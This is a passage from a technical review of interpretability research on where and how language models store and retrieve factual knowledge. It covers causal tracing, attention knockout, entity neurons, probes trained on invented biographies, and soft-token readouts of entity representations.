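Adding components together can also obscure the information in one of them. Robbani (2026), in *Readable, Faithful, Used*, tested whether demographic groups that answer surveys alike also have similar vectors in Mistral-7B, using 169 groups such as Democrats aged 18 to 29. For groups defined by religion and party, the best attention head had a rank correlation of 0.44 with the survey data on held-out groups or prompts, against 0.17 for the best layer output. Random slices of the layer output, the same size as a head's vector, scored 0.18, so the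 head's smaller size does not explain its lead. Heads outscored layer outputs in five of the six kinds of group. MLP outputs behaved much like the layer output. Robbani attributes the gap to dilution, since the residual stream adds a few informative heads to many others.

Information that was easier to read from the vectors did not necessarily have more influence on the answer. Robbani replaced all the head outputs of one layer at a time, at the word that identifies the group. This had the clearest effect on the answer for a kind of group whose vectors matched the surveys poorly. For the kind that matched best, no single layer had an effect that remained significant after statistical correction.

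### Causal tracing

Causal tracing measures influence directly. Meng and colleagues run the model three times on a prompt such as "The Space Needle is in downtown":

1. In the clean run, the model sees the normal prompt and predicts "Seattle". The researchers save all activations.
2. In the corrupted run, they add random noise to the embeddings of the name's tokens, with a standard deviation three times that of the embeddings themselves. The model can no longer tell which building the prompt is about, and the probability of "Seattle" drops.
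3. In the restoration run, they keep the noise but put back one saved activation at one position and layer. Everything after that point runs normally.

Two differences summarise the outcome:

$$\text{total effect} = P_{\text{clean}} - P_{\text{corrupted}}, \qquad \text{indirect effect} = P_{\text{restored}} - P_{\text{corrupted}}$$

If the probability of "Seattle" were 60% in the clean run, 5% with noise and 30% after the restoration, the total effect would be 55 percentage points and the indirect effect 25. The restored vector would then carry enough information about the Space Needle to recover almost half of the probability lost to the noise.

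Meng and colleagues averaged these effects over 1,000 facts in GPT-2 XL. The total effect was 18.6 percentage points. Restoring the layer output at the last token of the name recovered 8.7 points at layer 15, the best layer. They also restored the MLP and attention outputs separately, several consecutive layers at a time. At the last token of the name, the MLPs recovered up to 6.6 points and attention only 1.6. At the last token of the prompt, attention mattered more.

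A further experiment tests whether the effect of restoring a vector depends on the MLPs above it. The researchers restore the clean layer output at the last name token but fix the later MLP outputs at that token at their values from the corrupted run. Restoring a low layer then loses its effect, while restoring a high layer works almost as well as before. In the model with one write at layer 5, the clean vector at layer 3 would identify the tower but not yet contain "Paris", so restoring it would help only if the MLP at layer 5 could respond to it. From layer 5 onwards, the stream would already contain the answer. Fixing the attention outputs produced no similar change in GPT-2 XL.

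From this, Meng and colleagues proposed that middle-layer MLPs take in a vector that identifies the subject and output the subject's properties, which attention in the high layers then copies to the end of the prompt. They conjectured that any of the middle MLPs could store a given fact equally well.

The averages are more dependable than the trace of a single fact. In *KNOWLEDGEDEBUGGER*, Benz, Stöpler and colleagues (2026) traced the Eiffel Tower's link to Paris in the same model under three wordings. The strongest layer was 16 for "is in the middle of", 12 for "You can find the Eiffel Tower in the city of" and 20 for a sentence about the most iconic structure. These few examples come from a software tool demonstration, but they show that the best layer for one sentence may reveal little. The type of noise can also shift a trace.

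Benz and colleagues also found the answer suspiciously early in the layer outputs for two prompts about the Space Needle that ended in "downtown". "Seattle" was among the ten highest-scoring tokens by layer 2 or 3, far below the layers identified by tracing. It no longer appeared that early when they moved "downtown" to the start of the sentence. They suspect that the model had merely associated "downtown" with "Seattle".

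### Attention knockout and attribute counts

Tracing finds activations that are enough to restore an answer. Geva and colleagues asked a different question: by what route does the information reach the last position, where the model predicts the answer? They took about 1,200 prompts that GPT-2 XL completed correctly, and as many for GPT-J, and cut connections between positions. To stop position $r$ from attending to position $c$, they set

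$$M_{rc} = -\infty$$

in the attention mask of every head in a layer. The weight on that connection becomes zero, just as the causal mask gives zero weight to later words. They did this over nine neighbouring layers at a time in GPT-2 XL and five in GPT-J, because information blocked in only one layer could cross in the next.

For "Beats Music is owned by", Geva and colleagues blocked attention from "by" either to the name or to the other words. Blocking the name in the middle and upper layers reduced the probability of the correct answer by up to 60%. Blocking the other words reduced it by 35–45%, and the largest drop came from blocking earlier layers. The last position therefore receives the relation, here ownership, before it receives the information it needs from the name. Geva and colleagues acknowledge that information may have leaked across before the blocked layers, so the method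 finds critical connections but may miss others.

They then examined what the vector at the last token of the subject's name contained by the time the model used it. They applied the logit lens, the model's own output step, to this vector and took the 50 highest-scoring tokens. For each subject, they also collected words from Wikipedia paragraphs about it, leaving out common words and word fragments. The attributes rate is the share of the 50 tokens that appear in this collection.

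At the last name token, the rate climbed through the layers to nearly 50%, and in the middle and upper layers it was far higher than at other positions. The average of the name's input embeddings scored only 4.1% in GPT-2 XL and 11.5% in GPT-J, so most of the increase came from the blocks. To find out which part of the blocks was responsible, the researchers set either the MLP or the attention outputs at this token to zero for ten consecutive layers and measured the rate at layer 40 of GPT-2 XL. Zeroing the early MLP outputs cut the rate by about 88% on average, while zeroing the attention outputs cut it by less than 30%.

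The attributes rate counts related words, which is a weaker test than counting correct facts. The top tokens for Sukarno, Indonesia's first president, include "Jakarta" but also "Bangkok" and "Thailand". The output step also gives only an approximate reading of early layers, because the model normally applies it at the end. This approximation affects the knockout comparison less, since both removals were scored at the same late layer.

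At the last position, the model's eventual answer appears more often in attention updates than in MLP updates. Geva and colleagues applied the output step to each block's update at that position and checked whether the top token was the answer. In GPT-2 XL, at least one attention update met this test for 68.2% of prompts, while at least one MLP update did for 31.3%. When they blocked attention to the name, the share for attention fell to 30.2%.

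These heads do more than copy an answer that already stands out at the name. When a head's layer extracted the answer, the answer's average rank in the vector at the name was about 1,000th, so the attention block raised it above hundreds of other candidates. In 30.2% of these cases in GPT-2 XL and 39.3% in GPT-J, the researchers found a head whose weights linked the subject's tokens to the answer. A strict division in which MLPs hold facts and attention moves them is therefore too simple, even for the models on which the idea was based.

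### Athletes and their sports

In 2023, the interpretability team at Google DeepMind studied in more detail how Pythia 2.8B recalls which sport an athlete plays. They used 1,500 baseball, basketball and American football players for whom the model gave the correct sport more than 50% probability. This threshold was meant to exclude lucky guesses, which are a concern when there are only three possible answers.

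Attention heads in the first two layers combine the name by bringing information about its earlier tokens to the last one, but a linear probe cannot yet predict the sport well there. For names with two tokens, the combined vector is close to a plain sum of one vector for the first name and one for the surname. MLPs 2 to 6 then convert it into a vector from which a probe can predict the sport with about 90% accuracy, and accuracy levels off around layer 8. Replacing all attention outputs from layer 2 onwards with their averages did little harm, which is strong evidence that the MLPs perform this lookup.

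The prompts contained an example about another athlete's sport, so the model might have looked up sports only because of that example. The researchers tested this by running the model on each name with only a start marker before it. Accuracy dropped a little. With both the example and the later attention outputs removed, accuracy was still 85% at layer 6 and up to 94% when they included more layers.

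Most of the extraction depends on one attention head in layer 16. This head attends from the end of the prompt to the last name token and raises the score of the correct sport. The team built a probe directly from the head's weights and the model's output vectors for the three sports. Replacing everything from layer 16 onwards with this probe lowered accuracy only from 100% to 98%. The team did not train the probe on labelled athletes, so it could not have learned their sports from the labels.

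The same head also attends from the last name token to itself and writes the sport there a second time, and several other heads read it from that position. A probe on layer 16's attention output could therefore find the sport at the name, ten layers after the MLPs looked it up. The study covers one model and one easily separated attribute. The team conjectured that models recall other kinds of fact by similar mechanisms, but did not test this.

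### Models that depart from the MLP account

GPT-2 XL, GPT-J and Pythia have similar designs, so newer models may recall facts differently. *Do All Autoregressive Transformers Remember Facts the Same Way?* (Choe, Cho and colleagues, 2025) compared 17 models from the GPT, LLaMA, Qwen and DeepSeek families, using 100 facts that each model predicted correctly.

The first experiments used causal tracing. In GPT and LLaMA models, restoring early MLP outputs at the last token of the name had the largest effects. In Qwen models and in DeepSeek models distilled from Qwen, restoring early attention outputs also had a strong effect, often concentrated in a single layer. The DeepSeek model built on LLaMA resembled LLaMA, so the pattern depends on the base model, not on which company trained it further.

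Next, they restored a clean layer output but kept the most influential attention or MLP layers at their corrupted values. The table shows how much of the tracing effect this removed.

| Model | Attention held to corrupted values | MLPs held to corrupted values |
|---|---|---|
| GPT-2 XL | 31.3% | 69.5% |
| LLaMA-3.2-1B | 10.8% | 89.4% |
| Qwen-2.5-1.5B | 8.3% | 83.6% |
| DeepSeek-R1-Distill-Qwen-1.5B | −0.1% | 83.6% |

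By this measure, Qwen depends on its MLPs as heavily as LLaMA does. Choe and colleagues argue that the measure misses attention's role because information can bypass a severed attention layer. They therefore tried knockout, setting the outputs of five consecutive layers to zero at the last token of the name. They scored the result with a looser version of the attributes rate that also accepts words of similar meaning. Removing early attention caused a large drop in this score in most Qwen models, while removing early MLPs caused the largest drop in GPT models and LLaMA-3.1-8B.

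The two tests conflict, and setting a block's output to zero may exaggerate the block's importance, because later blocks then receive vectors unlike those they received in training. The safest conclusion is that early attention contributes more in Qwen than in GPT. This does not mean that Qwen can recall facts without its MLPs, and the tracing results for the larger Qwen models show that both attention and MLPs contribute.

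Results also varied within model families. GPT-2 Large had a marked early attention effect in tracing. LLaMA-3.2-3B resembled a GPT model in tracing but Qwen under knockout, and the 7-billion-parameter DeepSeek model distilled from Qwen gave inconsistent results.

The difference between the families remained when Choe and colleagues tested 100 facts about single-token subjects, so the need for early attention to gather the pieces of a name does not seem to explain Qwen's results. The two groups also did not differ consistently in MLP size, number of heads, type of attention or vocabulary size. For instance, LLaMA-3.2-1B and Qwen-2.5-1.5B use the same type of attention and have MLPs of similar size. The cause may be training or a combination of design choices.

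*Too Late to Recall* (2025) finds that attention plays a role in every language model it covers, with effects in early MLP and attention blocks at the name's tokens and in middle and late blocks at the end of the prompt. When a picture replaces the name, LLaVA-type models, which add image input to an existing language model, show only the middle and late effects, while Gemma-3-12B and Qwen2.5-VL-7B also show the early ones.

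### Entity cells

A finer search looks inside the MLP output, which is itself a sum. If $a_j$ is the activation of neuron $j$ and $w_j$ is the matching column of $W_F$, then

$$m = \sum_j a_j w_j$$

so each neuron writes its own fixed vector, scaled by how strongly it responds. Yona, Barzilay and colleagues (2026), in *Friends and Grandmothers in Silico*, looked for neurons that respond to one particular entity. They call these entity cells, after the "grandmother cell" of neuroscience, a hypothetical brain cell that fires only for one person.

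They recorded every MLP neuron at the last token of a name in prompts such as "The origin of Donald Trump" and "The role of Donald Trump". To make neurons comparable, they converted each activation to a standardised value $z$, using the neuron's mean and standard deviation over 399 general prompts. The stability score of a neuron is

$$S = \frac{(\text{mean of } z)^2}{\text{standard deviation of } z + \epsilon}$$

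where $\epsilon$ is a tiny constant that prevents division by zero. A high score requires a strong response that hardly changes as the question about the entity changes. The top-scoring neuron becomes the candidate cell.

Yona and colleagues ran this search on 200 popular entities in seven models. In Qwen2.5-7B, which gave the clearest results, the top cell was in layers 0 to 5 for 99% of the entities, although the search covered all 28 layers. Barack Obama's cell was in layer 2 and stayed the same for most misspellings of his name. "FBI" shared a cell with the agency's full name, and "Paris" had the same cell in several scripts.

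Some entities in the published list share a cell, which complicates the idea of one cell per entity. Japan shares a cell with the Empire of Japan, Madrid with Atlético de Madrid, and Troy with Helen of Troy. Both names in each pair end in the same word, and the researchers read the activations at the end of the name, so some cells may respond to a word or a broader concept. The results for "FBI" and for other scripts show that spelling alone cannot explain the responses.

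The score can be unstable because the study used only two prompts per entity. Suppose one neuron has $z$ values of 10 and 12, and another has 4 and 4.1. The first responds far more strongly, but its score is $11^2/1 = 121$, while the second scores $4.05^2/0.05 = 328$. Two nearly equal values can occur by chance, so the tests that change the cells matter more than the ranking.

In the first of these tests, the researchers multiplied a cell's activation by a factor they lowered from 1 to −3. At −3, the model's normalised score on questions about Obama had fallen from 1 to 0.123, while its score on questions about Donald Trump was still 0.996. Of the 200 cells, 131 passed the test, meaning the change damaged recall of the matching entity without making the model break down.

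Scaling a neuron's activation by 0 removes its contribution $a_jw_j$. Scaling it by −3 reverses the contribution and changes the output by $-4a_jw_j$, four times as much as removal does. A model that can recall facts about Obama without the neuron might still fail under this larger change. The test therefore shows that the neuron's direction can selectively disrupt facts about Obama, but not that the model needs the neuron to recall them.

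In the second test, Yona and colleagues tried to recover facts about an entity without giving the model its name. In questions such as "Who is the spouse of X?", they set the vector at "X" to an average over many entities and then activated one entity's cell. They used 109 questions that the model could answer when given the name, all about entities whose cells had passed the first test. They counted an answer as correct if its first token was among the model's five most likely next tokens. Activating the matching cell produced correct answers to 63.3% of the questions, compared with 1.8% for the average vector alone and 1.8% for the average vector with another entity's cell.

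That is a large difference, and the wrong-cell control shows that activating an arbitrary cell is not enough. But the starting vector already represented "X" as some kind of entity, so the cell only had to specify which one. The researchers also tried nine strengths, from 1 to 200 times the normal difference from the average, and kept the best for each entity, which they acknowledge can inflate the reported success rate. Fixing one strength in advance, or choosing it on one set of questions and testing it on another, would give a fairer estimate.

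Instruction tuning changed the top cell for only 10 of the 200 entities in Qwen2.5-7B. In Qwen3-8B, the cells were again in early layers, but changing them had weaker effects. Results were poorer still outside the Qwen family, even though the researchers activated up to five neurons at once.

| Model | Cells that passed the first test, of 200 | Of these, entities recalled through their cells |
|---|---|---|
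| OLMo-7B | 37 | 23 |
| OpenLLaMA-7B | 33 | 12 |
| Llama-3.1-8B | 40 | 5 |
| Mistral-7B | 40 | 5 |

The candidate cells in these four models were also spread over more layers and tended to be deeper. In OLMo, suppressing a cell harmed the control entity too.

Single MLP neurons work best in Qwen, which is odd because Choe and colleagues found early attention so important in that family. Both findings could be true of the same model. An early attention block may supply the information an MLP neuron needs to recognise Obama, and the neuron may then write a vector that later blocks use to find his spouse or birthplace. If so, knocking out early attention would stop the neuron from activating. Recording these neurons in Qwen2.5-7B during an attention knockout would test this.

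## Reading facts through marker tokens and a retrained embedding layer

Nobody knows exactly which sentences about Barack Obama were in the training data of a model like Qwen2.5, or how often they appeared. This makes it hard to explain why a fact is readable at a name in one model but not in another. In *Physics of Language Models*, Allen-Zhu and Li (2023) avoided this problem by inventing 100,000 people and training small models from scratch on their biographies. They could then change the wording of the biographies and check where in the text each fact became readable.

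These probes also intervene more than the linear probes described so far. They retrain part of the embedding layer, and one places the name between two marker tokens, which are added to the input to mark a name or give the probe a position to read from.

### A hundred thousand invented people

One of these people is Anya Briar Forger, who was born in Princeton on October 2, 1996, studied Communications at MIT and works for Meta in Menlo Park. Allen-Zhu and Li drew her name and first five attributes independently at random. Her employer determines the sixth attribute, the city where she works.

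| Attribute | Possible values | Accuracy of the best fixed guess |
|---|---|---|
| Birth date | 67,200 | 8.3% |
| Birth city | 200 | 2.5% |
| University | 300 | 37.0% |
| Major | 100 | 4.0% |
| Employer | 263 | 1.5% |
| Employer's city | Follows from the employer | 14.8% |

The last column refers to the first token of the answer, which for a birth date is the month. The figure for universities is high because many of their names begin with the same word.

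Making the attributes independent removes the usual shortcuts for guessing one from another. In real data, a degree from MIT makes some employers more likely than others, and names can be just as informative. Garg largely predicted where real places are from the spelling of their names alone. In the invented population, Anya's name and university give no information about her employer. Only the employer's city can be inferred from another attribute.

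Each biography has six sentences, one per attribute, and each sentence follows one of about 50 templates. In the simplest version, every person has a single biography, the sentences always come in the same order, and the full name appears only in the first. Allen-Zhu and Li varied this by writing up to five differently worded biographies per person, shuffling the sentences, and replacing pronouns with the full name. They also had a Llama model write more natural biographies, and the probes gave similar results on those.

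The main model has the shape of the smallest GPT-2, with 12 layers and 768-dimensional vectors. It predicted the attribute tokens in its biographies with well over 99% accuracy, whichever version it was trained on. Differences in results between the versions therefore don't come from how well the model memorised its text.

### Reading inside a biography and at a bare name

Position-based probing feeds a biography into the trained model and reads the output of the last layer at six positions, each just before one of the attributes. In Anya's biography, the first position is "on" in "was born on October 2, 1996", and the fifth is "at" in "had a professional role at Meta Platforms". At every position, a linear classifier is trained to predict all six attributes, including those that come later in the text. If the classifier can predict Meta at "was born on", the model must have connected the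 employer to the name. If it can do so only at "professional role at", the model may have needed the sentences in between.

Query-based probing removes the biography and leaves only a start token, the person's full name and an end token. The classifier reads the last layer's output at the end token. This is a stricter test of what the model can recall from the name alone, since even the phrase "was born on" might help it recall a birth date.

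In both methods the pretrained weights stay frozen, but the researchers add a trainable update to the embedding matrix $E$:

$$E' = E + AB$$

$A$ is a $V \times r$ matrix and $B$ is an $r \times 768$ matrix, where $V$ is the vocabulary size and $r$ is the rank of the update. The rank is 2 for position-based probing and 16 for query-based probing. Allen-Zhu and Li include the update because classification is a new task for the model and, in query-based probing, a bare name is also an unfamiliar kind of input. They train a separate update and classifier for each attribute. In position-based probing, they use the same pair at all six positions, so a jump in accuracy between positions cannot come from a better-trained probe at the later one.

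### Where the employer becomes readable

With one unvaried biography per person, accuracy for the employer was 1.2% just before the birth city, 1.3% just before the university and 2.4% just before the major, then 99.5% just before the employer. The model had memorised the text, but it apparently needed the earlier sentences to produce the next fact. Allen-Zhu and Li describe this as flawed logic, because the model links Meta to a certain birthday and university together instead of to Anya.

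With five reworded and shuffled biographies per person, the probe predicted the first token of every attribute with at least 99.8% accuracy from the first position.

The researchers then fine-tuned each model on questions such as "What is the birth city of Anya Briar Forger?" for half of the people and tested it on questions about the other half. The table compares each model's average accuracy on the test questions with the position-based probe's accuracy at the first position.

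| Biographies for each person | Birth city readable | Employer readable | Questions answered |
|---|---|---|---|
| One, fixed order | 5.9% | about 2% | 9.7% |
| One, shuffled | 19.2% | 21.4% | 4.4% |
| Five, reworded, fixed order | 44.6% | 5.5% | 41% |
| Five, same sentences, shuffled | 58.0% | 97.0% | 70% |
| Five, reworded and shuffled | 100% | 99.9% | 96.6% |

The two measures broadly rise together, but not in every row. Shuffling a single biography made both attributes easier to read but lowered the question score. Shuffling removed the advantage of the fixed order, in which the birth date always comes straight after the name and the model answered 33% of questions about it.

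Repeating the full name also raised first-position accuracy for the employer from 5.5% to 98.1%, using five reworded biographies with their sentences in a fixed order. So the sentences don't have to be reordered, as long as the name keeps appearing near each fact.

Query-based probing tracks question answering more closely. Its accuracy was high on the versions of the data where fine-tuned models answered well and low on the others. Allen-Zhu and Li found the same link in a bidirectional model, in which every token can attend to every other. In that model, probing and question answering were both accurate for birth dates and majors but poor for most other attributes.

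After fine-tuning, models trained on unvaried text still had close to zero accuracy on new people for most attributes. This held across many settings, and for a model with 682 million parameters that saw each person 1,350 times in training. Mixing the questions about half of the people into training from the start gave 86.6% accuracy on the other half, even with a single unvaried biography per person.

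Varied text about some people can also help a model answer questions about others. Allen-Zhu and Li added 100,000 "celebrities", each with five reworded and shuffled biographies, to a population of people with only one shuffled biography each. Accuracy on questions about the original people rose from 4.4% to 86.8%, although their biographies had not changed and the fine-tuning questions concerned only celebrities. The probes also found the original people's attributes at earlier positions. In a similar experiment with the Llama-written biographies, adding text from Wikipedia and books did not have this effect, which suggests that the extra text has to resemble the biographies.

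### Why variation moves facts to the name

Later work suggests that attention is part of the explanation. Zucchet, Bornschein and colleagues (2025), in *How do language models learn facts?*, trained 8-layer models on their own version of the biographies, with the full name in every sentence and the sentences in random order. The models first learned how common each attribute value was. Their performance then hit a long plateau, whose length was roughly proportional to the number of people, before they began to learn facts about individuals. During this plateau, the models increasingly attended to the name when predicting an attribute.

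To test whether attention was holding learning back, Zucchet and colleagues trained new models using attention weights from saved copies of an earlier model. When the weights were saved after the earlier model's plateau, the new model had no plateau. They argue that training on a wrong prediction can correct what the model computes at the name only if attention already connects the name to the position where the prediction is made. In unvaried biographies, the birth date and birth city always come first and together identify nearly every person, so the model may learn to attend to them instead of the name when predicting later attributes.

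*Towards Understanding Continual Factual Knowledge Acquisition of Language Models* (2026) supports this account. In one-layer models, tokens that appeared with many different answers in training received less attention, with correlations below −0.8. Pythia-160M and Qwen2.5-0.5B also attended more to people's names after training on varied text.

Varying a text's formatting can help even when its wording stays the same. In *Enhancing LLM Knowledge Learning through Generalization* (2025), training Qwen 2 1.5B on biographies with varied formatting, such as extra spaces or text wrapped around the passage, raised the share of exactly correct answers from 7.1% to 24.3%. That is still far below what rewording and shuffling achieved in Allen-Zhu and Li's models. Lee, Huang and colleagues (2026) found in *Knowledge Acquisition During Pre-training?* that paraphrases helped only at smaller batch sizes.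 For the same number of training tokens, reformulating the underlying concepts helped more than paraphrasing, even when the test was to recall nearly verbatim sentences.

Experimenters now often build variation into invented data from the start. *Physics of Language Models* (2025), a later instalment of Allen-Zhu's series, describes biographies with newly chosen sentences each time they appear in training. *Why Pretraining Fails to Share Cross-Lingual Knowledge* (2026) uses 200 to 300 short generated documents per entity in each language, although it notes that five versions were enough for Allen-Zhu and Li.

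### How many numbers the probe trains

Allen-Zhu and Li call their probes nearly linear. The classifier is linear, but the embedding update acts before all 12 layers, so its effect on the final vector is not. It is also large. For a vocabulary of 50,256 tokens, the size they use in their count, an update of rank $r$ has

$$50{,}256\,r + 768\,r = 51{,}024\,r$$

trainable parameters. The classifier has 768 weights for each possible answer, so predicting one of 263 employers takes 201,984, leaving aside any bias terms. A normalisation layer in front of the classifier adds 1,536.

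| | Position-based, rank 2 | Query-based, rank 16 |
|---|---|---|
| Embedding update | 102,048 | 816,384 |
| Classifier for the employer | 201,984 | 201,984 |
| Normalisation | 1,536 | 1,536 |
| Total | 305,568 | 1,019,904 |

In query-based probing, the update is about four times the size of the classifier. Retraining the whole embedding matrix would take 38.6 million parameters.

Training changes a row of $A$ only if its token occurs in the input, so much of the update is never used. In query-based probing, the input contains only names and two marker tokens, and the names come from pools of 400, 400 and 1,000. If the names break into 2,000 different tokens, the part of the update that is used has $2{,}000 \times 16 + 16 \times 768 = 44{,}288$ parameters, about a twentieth of the full count.

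### What the embedding update could learn by itself

A probe with this many parameters could memorise a lot about the people it trains on, but it trains on only 50,000 of them and is tested on the other half. Allen-Zhu and Li drew the attributes independently of the names, so the probe cannot infer Anya's employer from the employers of other people called Anya or Forger. If Anya is in the test half and the probe predicts Meta from her name, the link must have come from the frozen weights. Few studies of real entities can rule out the probe's training as the source so cleanly.

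The models trained on unvaried text have the same architecture and are tested with the same probe, yet accuracy for the employer stays near chance until just before the text states it. Allen-Zhu and Li do not report running the probe on a model with random weights, a control that a related method includes, but this comparison shows that training the update and the classifier is not enough to produce a high score.

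The employer's city is an exception. In the unvaried version, the probe could predict it with 69.1% accuracy just before the text named the employer. The model was about to write that name, so its vector identified the employer almost perfectly. With about 190 training examples for each employer, the probe itself could have learned that Meta is based in Menlo Park. The score is therefore weak evidence that the model had recalled the city.

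Allen-Zhu and Li also tested whether a larger update would increase accuracy. They compared rank 2 with rank 4 for position-based probing and rank 16 with rank 64 for query-based probing, and concluded that the smaller updates were sufficient. For the models trained on unvaried text, they also added small trainable updates (LoRA) to the query and value matrices in the attention blocks. They report that this did not significantly increase accuracy either, but give no figures. The low scores are therefore probably not due to the update being too small.

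The rank comparison is less informative about how the high scores arise. The new embedding of token $t$ is

$$e'_t = e_t + a_t B$$

where $a_t$ is its row in $A$. Suppose only the end token has a nonzero row. Training can choose $B$ freely, so even an update of rank 1 can give the end token any embedding whatsoever. Because each attribute has its own update, the end token could come to work like a short question about the employer in one probe and about the university in another. The answer would still come from the frozen weights, but the model might compute it only because the altered input prompted it.

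Probes without an embedding update suggest that the model needs a cue for which attribute to recall. In *Understanding Fact Recall in Language Models*, Zhang, Heinzerling and colleagues (2025) fine-tuned Llama-3.2 3B, Pythia 2.8B and Qwen-3 4B on biographies of 10,000 invented people. Some models learned the biographies first and then questions about half the people, while others learned both together. Mixed training raised accuracy on questions about the remaining people by more than 38 percentage points. The researchers then froze each model completely and trained a linear classifier on its final layer.

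Zhang and colleagues gave the models either a bare name, such as "Meghan Charles", or the name with words indicating the attribute, as in "Meghan Charles was involved in work as". The classifier did much worse on the bare name. They also compared the name and attribute words with the whole preceding biography. For a person's job in Llama, the classifier's accuracy on the shorter input was 81.6% of its accuracy on the full text after mixed training, but only 47.8% after two-stage training.

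This is compatible with the near-perfect scores for Allen-Zhu and Li's best models, because Zhang and colleagues gave each person one biography in a fixed order and started from models already trained on ordinary text. Still, an update trained for one attribute could have the same effect as the phrase "was involved in work as". Running query-based probing on Allen-Zhu and Li's models without the update would show how much of the score depends on it.

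### What the last layer leaves open

Both of Allen-Zhu and Li's methods read only the output of the last layer, so we can't tell from a high score which of the 12 layers recalled the employer, or whether an attention or MLP block did. In its study of athletes, Google DeepMind's team traced the lookup to a few early MLPs by probing each layer and removing blocks. No information leaves a position after the last attention block, so a fine-tuned model that answers a question about Anya has to use what was computed at her name in earlier layers, which Allen-Zhu and Li's probes did not examine.

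A low score is just as hard to interpret, because the employer might be readable at layer 6 but not at layer 12, where training rewards the model only for predicting the next token. The failed fine-tuning makes this less likely for the unvaried models. Full fine-tuning can change every layer, so it could have taught the model to output a fact stored in its middle layers.

In *Towards Mechanistically Understanding Why Memorized Knowledge Fails to Generalize*, Dai, Rao and colleagues (2026) show how much the layer can matter. They fine-tuned six Qwen and Llama models on facts from biomedical and academic databases, then asked questions that required combining two of these facts. For example, a model might learn that a gene is expressed in embryos and that a drug targets that gene, then be asked to name a drug that targets genes expressed in embryos. The models recalled at least 97% of the single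 facts but answered only 5% to 18% of the combined questions.

For each combined question, Dai and colleagues copied the vectors at the starting entity, here "embryo", from one layer to another in the same model. With the best choice of layers, accuracy rose to between 18% and 54%, or 2.2 to 6.2 times its previous level. Copying adds no text or weights, so the models already had useful information at that entity, but in layers where the rest of the computation did not use it.

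These gains are an upper limit, because finding the most effective layers required knowing the right answers. But the researchers also trained models to make the entity's vector in one middle layer resemble its vector in a deeper layer, using the same pair of layers for every question. This improved accuracy in all four models they tried and nearly doubled it in Qwen2.5, without copying at test time.

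Facts may also appear at positions that neither probe reads. *Factual Retrieval in LLMs Is a Redundant, Distributed and Non-Contiguous Process* (2026) points out that when the words for the relation follow the name, the model can compute the attribute at those words or at the end of the prompt. A reading at a bare name would miss attributes computed there.

### Facts the model has learned but cannot retrieve

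Allen-Zhu and Li conclude that if fine-tuning cannot extract a fact, the model did not attach it to the name. Jang, Kim and Lee (2026), in *Learning a Fact Is Not Learning How to Retrieve It*, found a different reason for similar failures. They trained two copies of Pythia-410M on the capitals of invented countries, one using only statements such as "The capital of A is B" and the other using the same facts in five forms, including questions and commands. They then trained both copies identically on 1,000 new capitals, all written as statements.

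Both models completed "The capital of X is" correctly for more than 99% of the new countries tested. When prompted with "- Capital of X:", a form absent from both models' training, the model trained only on statements got every answer wrong, while the other answered 97.7% correctly. Both had learned the new facts equally well, so the difference came from the forms used to train them on other countries. The biography data showed a similar effect, with training on celebrities improving results for ordinary people.

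Jang and colleagues then located the failure by activation patching. Copying the vector just before the answer from a successful prompt into the failing one raised accuracy from 0% to 96.3%. A vector from a prompt about a different country worked almost as well, at 95.1%, so the copied vector cannot have supplied the answer. Replacing the vector at the country's name had no effect, so the problem was evidently not in that vector.

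The unvaried biographies must involve a further problem, because Allen-Zhu and Li's model was trained on questions about 50,000 people and still failed on questions about the rest. In "The capital of X is Y", only the name indicates the right answer, while in a fixed biography the employer follows four other facts about the same person.

Xu and Chen (2025), in *Provable Knowledge Acquisition and Extraction in One-Layer Transformers*, derive a related condition mathematically. In their model, fine-tuning has to cover enough of the ways the training text expressed each relation, but it does not have to revisit every fact. If it covers too few of those ways, facts can remain stored but inaccessible.

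Plain repetition can be enough to make facts extractable when the text is simple. In *Rote Learning Considered Useful*, Wu, Das and colleagues (2025) had eight language models memorise subject-object pairs joined by a meaningless token, then fine-tuned them on a few meaningful prompts. The models learned to answer such prompts from the memorised pairs. This seems to conflict with Allen-Zhu and Li's finding that text memorised word for word may never become extractable. The difference may be that these pairs contained no other facts about the subject from which a model could have predicted the answer.

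## Trained soft tokens as probes

The larger of Allen-Zhu and Li's embedding updates has more than 800,000 trainable numbers. In *On the Representations of Entities in Auto-regressive Large Language Models*, Morand, Mothe and Piwowarski (2025) train only one vector, which makes an otherwise unchanged model write out the name of the entity that an activation represents. The model receives this vector as if it were a token's embedding, although the vector doesn't correspond to any word. Researchers call it a soft token or, in this case, a task vector.

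The method reads the names of entities rather than facts about them. It is still relevant to locating facts, because most of the probes described so far assume that the vector at the last entity token identifies the whole entity.

### Writing a name from one activation

For a sentence that mentions the Eiffel Tower, the procedure has three steps:

1. The researchers run the model on the sentence and save $z^{\ell}$, the layer output at "Tower" after layer $\ell$.
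2. They start a new run whose input consists of $z^{\ell}$ and a soft token $\theta_{\ell}$. Both enter where word embeddings normally would, so $z^{\ell}$ passes through all the layers again, starting with the first.
3. The model writes one token after another. The answer counts as correct only if it matches the original name exactly.

Training looks for the soft token that makes the right names most probable:

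$$\theta_{\ell} = \arg\min_{\theta}\; -\sum_{\text{names}}\sum_{k}\log p\left(t_k \mid z^{\ell}, \theta, t_1,\dots,t_{k-1}\right)$$

where $t_1, t_2, \dots$ are the tokens of the name. All of the model's weights stay frozen, including the embedding layer, and each layer gets its own soft token. In Phi-2, a Microsoft model from 2023, a soft token has 2,560 numbers, about a four-hundredth of what the query-based probe for employers trains.

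Like a linear probe on saved vectors, a soft-token probe leaves the original run unchanged. But it writes to the second run, so any computation there may be elicitation, meaning it happens only because the probe's input prompts it.

Morand and colleagues used CoNLL-2003, news text with names marked, which gave them 22,449 training samples and 11,120 test samples. The median name has three tokens, and 87% of names have at least two. They tested Pythia models with 160 million to 6.9 billion parameters and three Phi models.

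### Reading with and without the original text

With only the two vectors as input, the best models (Pythia-6.9B, Phi-2 and Phi-3) wrote up to 65% of the names correctly. Vectors from the middle layers worked best.

In a second setting, the researchers put the original text in front of the two vectors, and Phi-2 reached 93%. The model can copy the name from the text through attention, so $z^{\ell}$ only has to indicate which name to copy. The 93% is therefore a poor measure of how much of the name the vector contains. The table shows how soft tokens trained in one setting performed in the other at layer 20 of Phi-2.

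| Soft token | Exact matches without the text | Exact matches with the text |
|---|---|---|
| Trained without the text | 64% | 15% |
| Trained with the text | 41% | 93% |
| Random vector | 0% | 0% |

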